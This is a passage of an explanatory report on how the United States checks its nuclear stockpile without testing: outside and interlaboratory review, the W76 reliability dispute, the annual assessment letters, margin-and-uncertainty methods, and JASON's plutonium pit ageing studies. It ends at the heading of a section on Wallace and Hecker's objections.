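The committee looked for problems that peer review had missed and reported no clear examples. This is encouraging, but an error that every reviewer missed would not appear in any records, and no nuclear test since 1992 could have exposed it. The committee also thought that designers often catch their own mistakes while preparing for a review, which may be the most important benefit of review. If so, a list of the faults reviewers found understates the value of review, though nobody has measured by how much.

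### Sandia's system and the British reviewer

A mathematical mistake got through several reviews at Sandia, unnoticed by staff or in-house reviewers. It concerned a safety signal in an arming, fuzing and firing system, the equipment that prepares a warhead to explode and sets it off. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found the mistake. The Air Force then made changes to mitigate the problem.

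The National Academies rightly present this as a success for outside review, but several inside reviews had failed to catch the error. They do not say how large the error was or when Sandia made it, so the public can't tell how dangerous it was. The Air Force evidently thought it serious enough to act on.

Sandia tests its parts by flying complete warheads on missiles, with a mock package in place of the nuclear one, and by exposing whole systems to harsh conditions on the ground. But a successful flight reveals little about a safety feature that matters only in a rare accident. Engineers depend heavily on analysis to assess such features, and a mistake in the mathematics can go unnoticed through many successful tests. Sandia is also under pressure to run fewer full-system tests because they are expensive.

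Sandia has more formal rules for its reviews than the design laboratories do. The NNSA requires interlaboratory reviews at important stages of a weapon's development. Sandia also runs internal reviews throughout a component's life, which are more rigorous for riskier or more complex components. The panel must include people with recent, relevant experience who are independent of the product. A separate Independent Surety Assessment team examines Sandia's systems in the stockpile and reports to the laboratory's director. Its members all come from Sandia and serve for up to three years.

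Sandia still has no full peer, though it can find specialists elsewhere for particular parts. Agnew and colleagues worried in 1999 that Sandia had no "sister laboratory", and noted that somebody had to scrutinize whole systems as well as single components. When the National Academies' committee questioned Sandia's staff in September 2014, it found that outside experts only occasionally took part in component reviews. Six days later, Sandia completed written guidance that called for wider use of outside experts.

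Sandia National Laboratories reports in its article *Yearlong evaluation process verifies weapons' reliability* that both internal and external reviewers check the information in its yearly letter on the stockpile. It does not say how many of the reviewers come from outside.

### Different codes and shared mistakes

Los Alamos and Livermore each have a peer but no nuclear tests, so they compare calculations made with different computer codes. In 1999 Agnew and colleagues wrote that the existing weapons codes contained tens of thousands of equations and numbers. Some came from dependable experiments or nuclear tests, some from detailed theory, and some from "a rough guess". Analysts adjusted the codes until the results matched past tests.

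A code can match an old test because two errors cancel each other out, and the same errors might not cancel in a weapon of that design after 30 years in storage. If Livermore's scientists use different numerical methods and a different equation of state for plutonium from the other laboratory's, they are unlikely to make the same pair of errors. When the two laboratories' answers differ, at least one has made a mistake, and both usually learn something about the weapon by looking for it.

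The codes cannot be completely independent, because both laboratories check them against the same archive of nuclear tests. This matters most for boosting, the use of fusion fuel in the first stage. In a plan quoted by Cochran and McKinzie (1998) in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Research and Development under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, the Energy Department acknowledged that non-nuclear experiments did not adequately cover this phase. If the old tests did not cover some condition, neither laboratory has data to correct the other.

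Staff transfers and shared codes, which already worried some observers, can also make the two laboratories' approaches more alike. Designers who move from Los Alamos to Livermore bring useful knowledge, but also their habits and assumptions, and they may later review the work of former colleagues. Sharing codes saves effort but allows one mistake to affect both laboratories' results. The National Academies recommended that the laboratories keep independent design capabilities and different methods, and thought the benefits would probably justify the extra cost.

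An invented example shows how much independence matters. Suppose a set of warhead calculations contains 1,000 errors, and each of two teams misses 10 per cent of them. If the teams' misses are unrelated, both will miss the same 10 errors, or 1 per cent of the total (10 per cent of 10 per cent).

Now suppose that half of each team's misses come from an assumption both teams share, so both miss the same 50 errors. Each team also misses another 50 of the remaining 950, and by chance about three of these will be the same. About 53 errors, or roughly 5 per cent, therefore get past both teams. The second team still helps, since one team alone would have missed 100, but more than five times as many errors get through as when the teams were independent.

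The table extends the example to a third team that also misses 100 errors and shares the same assumption.

| Share of each team's misses that comes from the common assumption | Missed by one team | Missed by both of two teams | Missed by all of three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| One tenth | 100 | 18 | 11 |
| Half | 100 | 53 | 50 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If half of the misses are shared, a third team that thinks like the first two removes only about three of the 53 remaining errors. A reviewer who missed 10 per cent of all errors but did not share the teams' assumption would leave only about five. Even a much less skilled outsider, who missed half of all errors, would leave about 26, compared with about 50 for the third team. This may be why a British reviewer with no experience of weapons systems found what Sandia's specialists had overlooked.

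Nobody has published real error rates for the laboratories, and they would be difficult to measure without knowing every error in advance. Real errors also differ in importance, and a disagreement may lead a team to investigate further and find other faults. The example still shows why the number of reviews is a poor guide to their value, since several hundred reviews by people with the same training could all miss the same mistake.

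### The public dispute over the W76

In April 2005 the New York Times reported that four scientists, one still at Los Alamos and three who had left, thought the W76 warhead was highly unreliable (Broad 2005, *A Fierce Debate on Atom Bombs From Cold War*). They believed that if it exploded at all, it would probably do so with too little force to be effective. The W76 then made up about 1,500 of the country's 5,000 active warheads.

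Richard Morse, a physicist who had once directed advanced bomb concepts at Los Alamos, led the critics. He was worried about the W76 warhead's radiation case, which has to hold together for microseconds after the first stage explodes so that the second stage can ignite. The designers had made the case unusually thin to save weight. Morse had studied Rayleigh-Taylor instability, a kind of turbulence, in laser fusion experiments and found that tiny variations in a case could start it. In 1996 he applied a similar analysis to the W76 and concluded that its case would probably fail.

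Morse had left Los Alamos in 1976 and returned 20 years later, in time to help with the review of the W76. He told Broad that he was "disinvited" soon after he raised his objection, and he moved to Sandia. Everet Beckner, who oversaw the arsenal at the NNSA, said the two laboratories' joint review had found that the W76 "looks like a pretty good weapon". If Morse's account is right, the organizers removed a critic from the review that officials later cited against him. But the organizers may have had good reasons to drop him, and only his account is public.

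In March 2004 Morse and three colleagues put their case to Beckner and other officials at a secret meeting in Los Alamos. Morse called it "a verbal mud-wrestling match" and complained that the officials were not candid. Beckner said the meeting and later analysis left him with "high confidence" in the design. The dispute became public that July, largely through John Fleck's reporting in the Albuquerque Journal. *W-76, Nuclear Testing and the Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (Lewis, 2005) recounts that it also produced two opposing letters, one from Morse and one defending the warhead. Within days of the first news reports, the director of Los Alamos had scheduled a secret symposium on the difficulty of understanding how radiation cases behave.

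The two sides were arguing about a large shortfall in yield. A definition given by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2006) required a reliable warhead's yield to be within 10 per cent of the design figure, and Morse predicted a yield well below that range.

Officials pointed out that the laboratories had exploded the W76 in Nevada. This was probably their best argument, since a case that always failed would have shown up in those tests. It was not conclusive, because Morse thought very small variations could cause the failure, and the warheads in submarines might have differed slightly from the ones tested. The low yield of the W84 had shown that engineers could overlook an important difference between a tested model and a production one. To judge this argument, an outsider would have needed to know how many W76s the laboratories had exploded, how closely those matched the production version,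 and what yields they gave.

Livermore's part in the review also counted in the warhead's favour, because its scientists had the skill to find a basic flaw in a Los Alamos design and, given the history between the laboratories, little reason to hide one. But the public had to rely on Beckner for the result, and he had an interest in defending the stockpile. He also said of the W76, "This is the one we worry about the most", which he had little need to admit. Both of his statements could be true, since a warhead can work and still leave little room for error. An unnamed nuclear scientist told Broad that the W76 was "the tightest design we had".

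Other people had reasons to want Morse's criticism of the W76 to be right or wrong, though those reasons did not show whether the physics was correct. Lewis, an arms control analyst, thought doubts about the W76 made a perfect excuse for anyone who wanted to resume testing or design new warheads. The government was then considering a replacement for the W76. The NNSA had reason to want the criticism to be wrong, because it was preparing to spend more than $2 billion on extending the life of the existing design.

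An outsider could reasonably have concluded that the W76 would probably work, because the laboratories had tested it and a capable rival had examined it. That conclusion would have been better supported if the Livermore team had published even a short unclassified statement on whether it had analysed Morse's argument with its own codes and whether any members agreed with him.

The government went ahead with the overhaul. In September 2009 the directors of Los Alamos and Sandia certified the refurbished warhead, the W76-1 (Sandia Lab News, 2009). Those two laboratories were responsible for the weapon, so their directors' signatures added little independent evidence. According to the National Academies, the nuclear part of the W76-1 is largely a rebuild of the original design with some changed materials. This suggests that officials did not accept Morse's case for a basic flaw. By 2020 a Livermore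 team was assessing the W76 every year, but its findings are secret.

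## The annual assessment of the stockpile

For the annual assessment, the director of Los Alamos writes a letter that goes to the President and draws on the findings of Livermore's teams. The directors of Livermore and Sandia each write one too, as does the commander of US Strategic Command, the military headquarters that plans how the country would use its long-range nuclear weapons.

The fullest public account of the process is GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007). GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, read the main reports from two yearly cycles and interviewed people who wrote and received them. Congress had asked for a description of the process, so GAO did not judge whether the directors' conclusions were correct.

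### From a test-ban promise to a law

President Clinton created the assessment in August 1995. He also promised to consider leaving a test-ban treaty if the Secretaries of Energy and Defense warned him that confidence in an essential weapon had failed, a promise known as Safeguard F. The Nuclear Weapons Council wrote procedures for the assessment in 1996.

President George W. Bush kept the assessment in 2001, even though the Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. Congress then made it a legal duty in the defence act for fiscal year 2003, which became law on 2 December 2002. Besides saying whether testing was necessary, the directors and the commander now had to name any tests that would be useful though not necessary, and say whether the country was ready to conduct them. The directors also had to use red teams and state whether their scientific tools were adequate.

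Clinton had called the new requirement a "certification", but laboratory officials now avoid using that word for the annual assessment. To them, a director certifies a warhead once, by establishing that it meets its military requirements, and it stays certified until someone decertifies or retires it. The annual assessment asks whether each type still meets the standards of its original certification. This makes the yearly task manageable, but a mistake in the original certification could persist. Richard Morse, for instance, complained that the W76's design had been wrong from the start.

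The duty survives in 2026 with some changes. In December 2025 Congress moved it to the part of the federal code that deals with the armed forces. The current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, contains several provisions that do not appear in GAO's description of the 2003 act:

- The Secretaries must send the letters to the President by 1 February, a month earlier than before.
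- If the President does not forward them to Congress by 15 March, their authors must brief the defence committees by 30 March.
- Anyone who calls for a nuclear test must explain why no other option would solve the problem.
- The NNSA may set up "dual validation teams", in which experts from one design laboratory evaluate the other's warheads using their own calculations and experiments. The Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process does much the same work.

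### One cycle

GAO found that a cycle took about 14 months, so each one overlapped with the next. In the 2005 cycle, the laboratories did their technical analysis between December 2004 and July 2005. The directors and the commander finished their letters by mid-October, and the Nuclear Weapons Council spent the following winter on a summary.

Staff first pick some weapons at random from the active stockpile, take them apart, inspect them, and test the parts in laboratories or on flights. If they find something that might matter, they open a "significant finding investigation" to establish what caused it, how many weapons have it, and how it affects them. The laboratories combine these results with computer simulations, new experiments and the records of old nuclear tests. Los Alamos keeps the test records in an archive called the National Security Research Center. Los Alamos National Laboratory's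 *Foundation of stockpile confidence* quotes an official as saying that the contents of the letter rest on the archive's data.

The design laboratory and Sandia then write a long technical report on each weapon type. Officials from the other laboratories, the military services and the NNSA review its three to five drafts. The reports have often described problems with the inspections. In the years before GAO's study, limits at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers dismantle the weapons, had contributed to a backlog. NNSA officials said this affected the laboratories' ability to make a complete assessment.

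Each director also has a red team, which must include experts from both of the other laboratories. Its members can question any employee without warning management. Some members are retired, which officials thought made them more independent. But the red teams GAO described had no budgets and could not run experiments or gather data. They could only question the people who had written the technical reports and make recommendations to the director. At Los Alamos, the red team's findings went to the director and senior weapons managers, while Livermore and Sandia shared theirs more widely with staff.

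The director draws on all of this to write the letter. It is legally due by 1 December, though the laboratories aim to finish by the end of September. Beyond what the statute requires, the director decides what the letter looks like. In November 2025 Sandia Lab News reported that Laura McGill had signed Sandia's letter for the first time as director, and that three independent teams had made their own assessments to check whether the staff had missed anything.

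The Strategic Advisory Group Stockpile Assessment Team advises Strategic Command separately. Every June the team holds a conference of about a week, the only time each year when everyone involved meets to discuss each weapon in technical detail. It then tells the commander how confident it is in each weapon type, whether it thinks a nuclear test is warranted, and where it disagrees with the laboratories or the NNSA. The commander's letter states whether confidence in each type has risen, fallen or stayed the same, and what the military could do instead if a type proved deficient.

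The Nuclear Weapons Council gathers the letters and adds an executive summary and a joint letter from the Secretaries of Energy and Defense. NNSA and laboratory officials doubted that the summary was worth the five months it took, but congressional staff and a former White House official told GAO that it helped them compare conclusions from one year to the next. The laboratory directors brief the Energy Secretary at length before the two Secretaries sign the joint letter, but the Defense Secretary had no formal briefing and relied on staff to raise any problems.

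Officials told GAO that if a weapon urgently needed a nuclear test, they would notify the Secretaries, the President and Congress at once rather than wait for the annual assessment. Before calling for a test, they would consider replacing a part, refurbishing the weapons, retiring some of them or relaxing a military requirement. A director could therefore report a serious fault and still truthfully write that no test was necessary, so the public can learn little about the condition of the warheads from that familiar assurance.

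### Why nobody may edit the letters

The Secretaries must send the President each director's letter "without change", though they may attach comments and reach different conclusions. The President must then forward everything to Congress and may also add comments.

Congress did not state its reasons in the provision. In practice, a Secretary who disagrees with a director has to do so where the President can read both views. If the departments could merge the letters into one agreed text, their staff would have good reason to negotiate the disagreements away, and the White House would not know there had been any. In the 2005 cycle, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate, and the commander of Strategic Command disagreed with the directors about the long-term need for nuclear testing. Both disagreements reached the President and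 Congress.

A companion law forbids anyone, including the President's representatives, from acting against a laboratory director for giving the President, the National Security Council or Congress a professional view of the stockpile. The text in PolicyRisk's *Advice to President and Congress Regarding Safety, Security, and Reliability* also protects the heads of the production plants and the members of the Nuclear Weapons Council. It does not mention red team members, weapons designers or managers below the director.

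Neither law would have helped Roy Woodruff much in the dispute over the X-ray laser. His own director held back his letters, and the present rules protect a director's letter from higher officials but don't give the director's subordinates a letter of their own. Someone in Woodruff's position today could take the objection to the red team. The director has to summarize and discuss the red team's findings, but would still choose the words of the summary.

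### Margins and uncertainties

Each technical report has to support a claim that the nuclear explosive package would still work. The laboratories do this with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, which GAO's earlier audit, *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), describes. Los Alamos and Livermore began to develop it in 2001, and the heads of their weapons programmes set it out in a 2003 paper. They needed it partly because the old nuclear tests mostly measured broad results such as yield, and only a few were designed to show how uncertain the designers should be about a particular stage of the explosion.

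Weapons experts first list the things that must go right for the warhead to work. For a petrol engine, the list might include the valves opening and the spark plugs firing. For each item, they decide what value would count as failure and calculate the value they expect. The margin, M, is the difference between the two values, and the uncertainty, U, is how far wrong that difference could be. The 2003 paper called M/U a confidence ratio.

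Suppose that a warhead's second stage needs at least 20 units of energy from the first stage, and that the designers expect it to receive 26. (All the figures here are invented.) M is 6. The designers think that their calculation of the first stage's output could be wrong by 2 units, and their estimate of what the second stage needs by another 2. Differences between individual warheads could account for 1 more. They now have to combine the three uncertainties, and there is more than one way to do it:

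- Adding them gives U = 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so M/U = 6/5 = 1.2.
- Taking the square root of the summed squares gives U = √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so M/U = 6/3 = 2.

Adding the errors is the cautious choice, because it allows for all three being as large as feared and in the same direction. The square root is appropriate if the errors are unrelated, since some will then probably offset others. The right value of U may lie between the two results. If a single flaw in a computer code caused both 2-unit errors, they would act as one 4-unit error, so U would be √(16 + 1), or about 4.1, and the ratio would be about 1.5. The three calculations give different ratios for the same warhead because they make different assumptions about how the errors are related.

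A ratio above 1 means the margin is larger than the estimated uncertainty. In the example, the second stage would ignite even if the estimate was wrong by the whole of U in the unfavourable direction. How reassuring that is depends on whether the designers meant U as an absolute limit on the error or only as a typical error, usually expressed as a standard deviation. The table gives the chance of failure under each meaning, assuming that errors follow a bell curve when there is no absolute limit.

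| M/U | U is an absolute limit | U is two standard deviations | U is one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2.3% | 16% |
| 1.2 | None | 0.8% | 12% |
| 2 | None | 0.003% | 2.3% |

The 2003 paper said that the laboratories should have confidence in a weapon only if the margin "significantly" exceeded the uncertainty (U) for every critical item, but it did not define "significantly". Without definitions of both that word and U, a reader who saw a margin-to-uncertainty ratio of 1.2 could not tell whether to worry.

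The ratio also covers only the errors that someone has thought of. If the designers in the example had overlooked a fourth error of 4 units, the true ratio would be 0.67 instead of the reported 1.2 by addition, or 1.2 instead of the reported 2 by the square root. Los Alamos could hardly have accurately quantified the W80's weakness in the cold before the nuclear test that revealed it.

A good ratio for one item is also weak evidence about the whole warhead. If ten independent things each had a 2 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one would do so is about 18 per cent. The stages of a real nuclear explosion affect one another, which makes the overall probability much harder to calculate. The NNSA's Science Council, an advisory group that reviewed the method in 2004, had seen no evidence that anyone could calculate that probability from the separate margins and uncertainties,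 even in principle. Los Alamos and Livermore replied that they did not try to. Yet GAO reported a year after its audit that Sandia calculates an overall reliability figure for each weapon, and that the two design laboratories use margins and uncertainties to support their part of it. Presumably expert judgement links the separate margins and uncertainties to the overall figure.

### Three laboratories and one method

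In 2006 GAO found that the laboratories agreed on the principles but differed on much of the practice. Livermore organized its analysis around "failure modes", meaning ways a weapon might go wrong, such as a change in how a factory makes a part. Los Alamos used "performance gates", points during the explosion at which the weapon must be in a certain state. The laboratories also calculated and combined their uncertainties differently. Livermore officials admitted that their method of combining uncertainties had limited scientific support and said they were working on better methods.

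For the W80, Livermore calculated a single ratio for an important failure mode, in which the first stage gives too little energy to drive the second. Its officials said they were comfortable with this because their weapons had a lot of margin. Los Alamos preferred not to give a single ratio for the W76, partly because the Defense Department might think the method more formal than it was. This was an honest worry about a new method, but the decision left no simple figure for the warhead that some of the laboratory's own scientists doubted most.

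Sandia and the design laboratories disagreed about whether Sandia used the method. Los Alamos and Livermore officials said Sandia could test its parts hundreds of times and rely on ordinary statistics. Sandia officials answered that they could not afford that many tests and in any case could not reproduce the conditions of a nuclear explosion. They said they had long used their own version of the method and the other two laboratories had left them out of the work.

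The NNSA defended the differences between the design laboratories as a benefit of having two, since scientists can be more confident in an answer they have reached in two ways. This is a good argument for separate computer codes and separate estimates of the same quantity, but a poor one for leaving the terms undefined. As the example shows, one team could report 1.2 and another 2 from the same data, and an official comparing two warheads might think the weapons themselves differed.

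Outside reviewers liked the method but thought it unfinished. In 2005, JASON called the method highly promising and found that the margin was large compared with the uncertainty for most of the failure modes it saw. It also found that some scientists and engineers at the design laboratories disagreed about whether expert judgement was part of the method. The chair of the JASON panel told GAO that the method was not yet mature enough for the panel to assess its reliability or usefulness.

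The Science Council's 2004 review had less effect than it might have had. The NNSA called it a "friendly review", with no consequences for budgets, and its findings went only to senior laboratory managers. An NNSA official told GAO that he had passed the recommendations to the laboratory directors to carry out as they saw fit. GAO questioned the NNSA's claim that the method was 10 per cent complete at the end of fiscal year 2004, because officials could not show how they had measured this. The NNSA accepted that it needed to manage the work better, but objected that the laboratories were already using the method successfully.

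Some of the disagreement had faded by 2007, when GAO described Sandia as using methods based on margins and uncertainties for its non-nuclear parts. By then, Strategic Command's advisers had asked all three laboratories to report on their use of the method. In 2009 an evaluation by the National Academies called the method an important and valuable framework for linking the technology and expertise behind the annual assessment, and recommended ways to develop it. That endorsement does not extend to the figures the laboratories calculate for any particular warhead.

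The method may soon have to support faster decisions. In a memorandum of February 2026, quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, the NNSA's deputy administrator for defence programmes, Dave Beck, called for "risk-informed certification processes" and reusable designs that would cut the time needed to modify the stockpile from decades to years. The wording could mean either concentrating effort on the largest uncertainties, as the method's inventors wanted, or accepting smaller ratios. For a novel weapon, the designers would also have fewer directly relevant nuclear tests with which to check U.

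### Directors judging their own laboratories

Each design laboratory's director is responsible for warheads that the laboratory maintains and, in most cases, designed. Critics can point out that the director's own staff write the technical report, that the red team reports to the director, and that the director summarizes its criticism. The laboratory also depends on money from the NNSA, whose administrator, Williams, asked for $27.4 billion for weapons work in fiscal year 2027 and wants new weapons soon enough to influence adversaries' decisions. A director who reported a fault could disrupt that schedule.

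However, a director could also benefit from writing a worrying letter. It might bring more research money, a new warhead or even a return to testing, and for years the laboratories argued publicly that they needed tests. The NNSA seems to have had this in mind when it told the laboratories not to use their technical reports to advocate particular upgrades or facilities. An outsider who knows only that directors are self-interested therefore can't tell which way their letters are biased.

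Defenders of the system rely partly on the director's signature. One named person takes responsibility for the judgement and cannot later blame a committee. If a red team warned of a fault and the director's letter left it out, an investigator with the right clearance could compare the two documents. That possibility deters concealment. The signature does less to prevent honest mistakes, because nobody has exploded an American warhead since the assessments began, and a director who wrongly vouches for one will probably never find out.

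The separate channels are easier to judge, because they produced different answers in the 2005 cycle. Those differences are more persuasive than the many years in which no assessment has led to a test. Honest directors with sound warheads would produce that record, but so would timid directors who would never ask for a test whatever they found. Timid directors would be less likely to disagree in writing about whether their tools were adequate. The commander of Strategic Command, who would have to rely on the weapons in a war, also has good reason to want to hear about faults.

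But the channels behind these letters share much of their information. Strategic Command's advisers are mostly retired from the laboratories, the armed forces or large defence contractors, and much of what they hear at their June conference comes from the laboratories. The military's own reports on each weapon also draw largely on the laboratories' technical reports. If the laboratories have misunderstood something about a warhead, the mistake could appear in every letter in the package. The system is therefore much better at stopping an official from suppressing a known problem than at finding one that the laboratories have missed.

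Moving the signature to an outsider would not solve this, since the outsider would need the same data and would know less about the weapon. More independent work would help. Another provision of the U.S. Code requires the NNSA's stockpile plan to include ways to give each laboratory full access to all weapons data, so that it can review the others' work rigorously. But the assessment law requires only the red teams. The NNSA can choose whether to set up the dual validation teams, which have to make their own calculations and pursue their own experiments.

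The public cannot follow a given year's assessment, because the law requires the package sent to the President and Congress to be "in classified form only". People outside government hear only brief assurances. Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, nominated to lead Strategic Command, supported the latest certification. In May, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told senators that the laboratory leaders and the commander had "again certified our weapon stockpile as reliable", according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

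## JASON and the lifetime of plutonium pits

JASON's members, unlike Strategic Command's advisers, mostly come from universities. Since 2004 they have studied several times how long a pit can stay in a warhead before its ageing plutonium makes the weapon unreliable. The answer affects how soon the country needs new pits, and the factories to make them will probably cost tens of billions of dollars. Supporters and opponents of those factories have both quoted JASON.

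### A group that picks its own members

JASON began in 1960 with 40 to 50 prominent scientists, who met for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, to work on technical problems for the Pentagon and other agencies. By 2002 all its members were tenured professors at major research universities, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). They had about 15 studies to do that year, and about half of their work was classified. New members must be distinguished researchers who can obtain security clearances.

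JASON's members choose its new members. In late 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had paid for much of JASON's work from the start, insisted that the group admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. The members refused because they decided that the three did not meet their standards. DARPA then cancelled its $1.5 million contract. Its spokesperson said that JASON was too focused on physics and had failed to adjust to the world after the Cold War. Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) reported that several members thought DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda.

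Another Pentagon office signed a $3.3 million contract with JASON in May 2002, so the group survived without giving in to DARPA. Its members could risk the quarrel partly because they had permanent jobs elsewhere. But DARPA's complaint had some basis. A group that picks its own members can keep out a sponsor's favourites, but it may also keep choosing people who think alike. Roy Schwitters, a member, replied that JASON had already recruited biologists, chemists, computer scientists and engineers.

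JASON has less control over its questions. A government agency commissions each study, sometimes because Congress has told it to. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit company, manages the group's money, meetings and secure rooms and coordinates the final report for the agency. The agency can then try to keep the report from the public even if it contains no secrets. For example, the Agriculture Department refused to release an unclassified JASON study of crop production because it considered the study part of its internal deliberations (Aftergood 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*).

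JASON lost its main contract again in 2019. The contract, which let any federal agency order a study, expired on 31 March. Three days earlier, the Pentagon had abandoned the competition for a replacement and offered to pay for a single study. Officials quoted by Inside Defense said that Mike Griffin, the Pentagon's technology chief, felt the group was no longer worth funding. In May, members of Congress from both parties protested that the government could lose "sober and sound advice" (FAS, 2019).

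The NNSA kept JASON running with a $5 million contract that covered only the NNSA's own studies, according to Exchange Monitor. In January 2020 it extended the contract for up to a year. One of the studies was about plutonium ageing, so JASON was reviewing the work of the agency it depended on for funding. The Pentagon resumed its old role in 2021 with a framework contract worth up to $47 million, for which MITRE was the only bidder.

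That contract, too, was about to run out in 2026. In May, when JASON had about 70 scholars, the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to manage it after 27 August, according to *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a page on HigherGov, a website that tracks government contracts. HigherGov (2026) also lists a separate order, worth up to $7.0 million, that pays for MITRE's support of the group until the end of February 2027. JASON therefore still has a sponsor, but one that has dropped it before and usually commits for only a few years at a time.

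### How plutonium damages itself

During the Cold War, the military seldom kept a warhead for more than about 25 years before replacing it with a new design, so few people needed to know how long a pit could last. In 1989, after an FBI raid, the government shut the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which had produced up to 1,200 pits a year. Planners at first thought that pits would last 45 to 60 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Longer Life Seen for Warhead Pits*. On that estimate, a pit made in 1980 could have reached its limit as early as 2025.

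Each year about one in 30,000 atoms of plutonium-239 decays into uranium and emits an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). The new uranium atom recoils and knocks thousands of its neighbours out of place. On average, every atom in the metal is displaced once every ten years, but about 90 per cent of displaced atoms return to a normal position within a fraction of a second (Heller 2012, *Plutonium at 150 years*).

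Scientists worried that the remaining damage might push the plutonium into a denser, more brittle form, and that the helium might collect in bubbles and weaken the metal. They were especially worried about void swelling, in which empty spaces inside an irradiated metal suddenly start to grow after years of apparent stability. A pit that swelled this way would probably not implode as designed.

In 1997 Livermore and Los Alamos began a long study of the problem. They searched the records of nuclear tests that had used pits of different ages for signs that the older ones had performed worse. They also measured samples from real pits 15 to 44 years old.

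No pit was close to 100 years old, so the scientists made plutonium that aged faster. They added 7.5 per cent by weight of plutonium-238, which has a half-life of 87 years, compared with 24,000 for plutonium-239. The mixture accumulated radiation damage about 16 times as fast as ordinary weapons plutonium. The scientists kept it warmer than the natural samples so that the displaced atoms would also return to their places faster. By 2006 the artificially aged plutonium had the equivalent of 65 years of damage. The laboratories then used computer models to estimate how a warhead's first stage would perform if its plutonium had properties like those of the aged samples.

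### The estimates of 2006

The NNSA announced the results in November 2006 in *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability*. The laboratories put the minimum lifetime of most pits at 85 years or more. JASON, which Congress had ordered the NNSA to bring in, put it at more than 100 years for most types. JASON added that the others had "clear mitigation paths", meaning officials had proposed or begun ways to deal with the problem.

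JASON's figure came from reviewing the laboratories' nearly finished assessment, not from a second measurement, according to *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the public summary of JASON's secret report. The summary's 13 authors included the physicists Freeman Dyson and Sidney Drell. The two minimums are consistent, since a pit that lasts at least 100 years also lasts at least 85, but neither the NNSA's announcement nor JASON's summary explains why they differ.

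The review took about two years. The laboratories briefed JASON in July 2004 and January 2005. JASON reviewed their use of past nuclear tests in January 2006 and met again that April to discuss the statistics. In June 2006 the laboratories presented most of their lifetime estimates for particular weapons. The NNSA had asked JASON six questions, including whether the laboratories were studying the right properties of plutonium, whether artificial ageing was a fair substitute for natural ageing, and whether the lifetimes were scientifically defensible.

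JASON found no evidence in the nuclear tests of any ageing process that would harm the stockpile within a century. Some important quantities in the test data were known to within 1 to 3 per cent, but the accuracy had varied over the years. JASON judged that the laboratories had extracted all the information about ageing they could from the data. It also found no sign of void swelling in naturally or artificially aged samples, and it saw theoretical reasons to think that this form of plutonium would never swell that way.

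JASON was less satisfied with the work on plutonium's strength. Aged plutonium was stronger than new plutonium in slow laboratory tests at ordinary pressure, but an implosion deforms the metal much faster and at much higher pressure. JASON said that nobody yet knew how far the slow tests applied to a nuclear explosion, and that the laboratories had not yet allowed for some possibly larger effects in the opposite direction. It also wanted samples with the equivalent of more than a century of ageing, so that the laboratories could estimate between measured points rather than beyond the last one.

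### What a pit's lifetime depends on

A pit's lifetime, as JASON used the term, depends on the rest of the warhead as well as on the plutonium. The method is the one the laboratories use in the annual assessment, which compares margin with uncertainty. Ageing slowly reduces the margin, and the pit's lifetime ends when the margin is no larger than the uncertainty. If M₀ and U₀ are the margin and the uncertainty when the pit is new, and ageing removes a known amount S of margin each year, the lifetime is

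T = (M₀ − U₀) / S.

In practice S is uncertain too, and that uncertainty matters more as the pit ages. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In every row, U₀ is 3 units and the pit loses 0.02 units of margin a year. In the last two columns, that rate could be wrong by 0.01 units a year.

| Margin when new | Lifetime if the rate is exact | Rate uncertain, errors added | Rate uncertain, square root of summed squares |
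|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 150 years | 100 years | 135 years |
| 4.5 units | 75 years | 50 years | 71 years |
| 3.5 units | 25 years | 17 years | 25 years |

The plutonium ages at the same rate in all three rows. A pit lasts 150 years in a warhead with plenty of margin but only 25 in one with little. Raising the smallest margin by one unit, perhaps by changing the fusion gas that boosts the first stage, would triple the pit's lifetime from 25 to 75 years without changing the plutonium.

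For this reason, Hemley and colleagues called ageing secondary to "the issue of managing margins", and a single lifetime for "the pits" is misleading. The public learned that the lifetimes of some types fell short of 100 years, but not which types or by how much.

### The Livermore results of 2012

By 2012 Livermore's natural samples were 50 years old and its artificially aged ones were equivalent to 150 years old. The chemist Brandon Chung measured the length of some samples to within a tenth of a micrometre, dipped others in liquid to find their density, and pulled a third set until it stretched or broke. The metal expanded by only about 0.25 per cent per century and showed no void swelling. Its helium bubbles stopped growing at one or two nanometres across. It became stronger and more brittle with age, but most of the strengthening happened in the first 20 years.

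Livermore concluded that pits should work as designed for up to 150 years. Pat Allen, who led the study, said the country could save tens of billions of dollars in the near term by not building a new factory, but should keep some ability to make pits in case of a surprise. A weapons laboratory has little reason to argue against an expensive new plant unless it believes the result, but Livermore had less at stake because this plant would have gone to Los Alamos.

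The measurements were careful, but most were slow tests of a kind whose relevance JASON had questioned in 2006. The samples were two or three centimetres long, and nobody had imploded them. Most came from Rocky Flats, which rolled and pressed its pits into shape. A new factory would probably cast pits in moulds, so Heller noted that scientists might have to begin separate ageing studies for new pits.

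A Los Alamos spokesman, however, told the Arms Control Association that the same results reaffirmed the decision to pursue a limited manufacturing capability at the laboratory. The Obama administration had already postponed a large plutonium building at Los Alamos by at least five years, saying that it was not yet needed.

### Wallace and Hecker object

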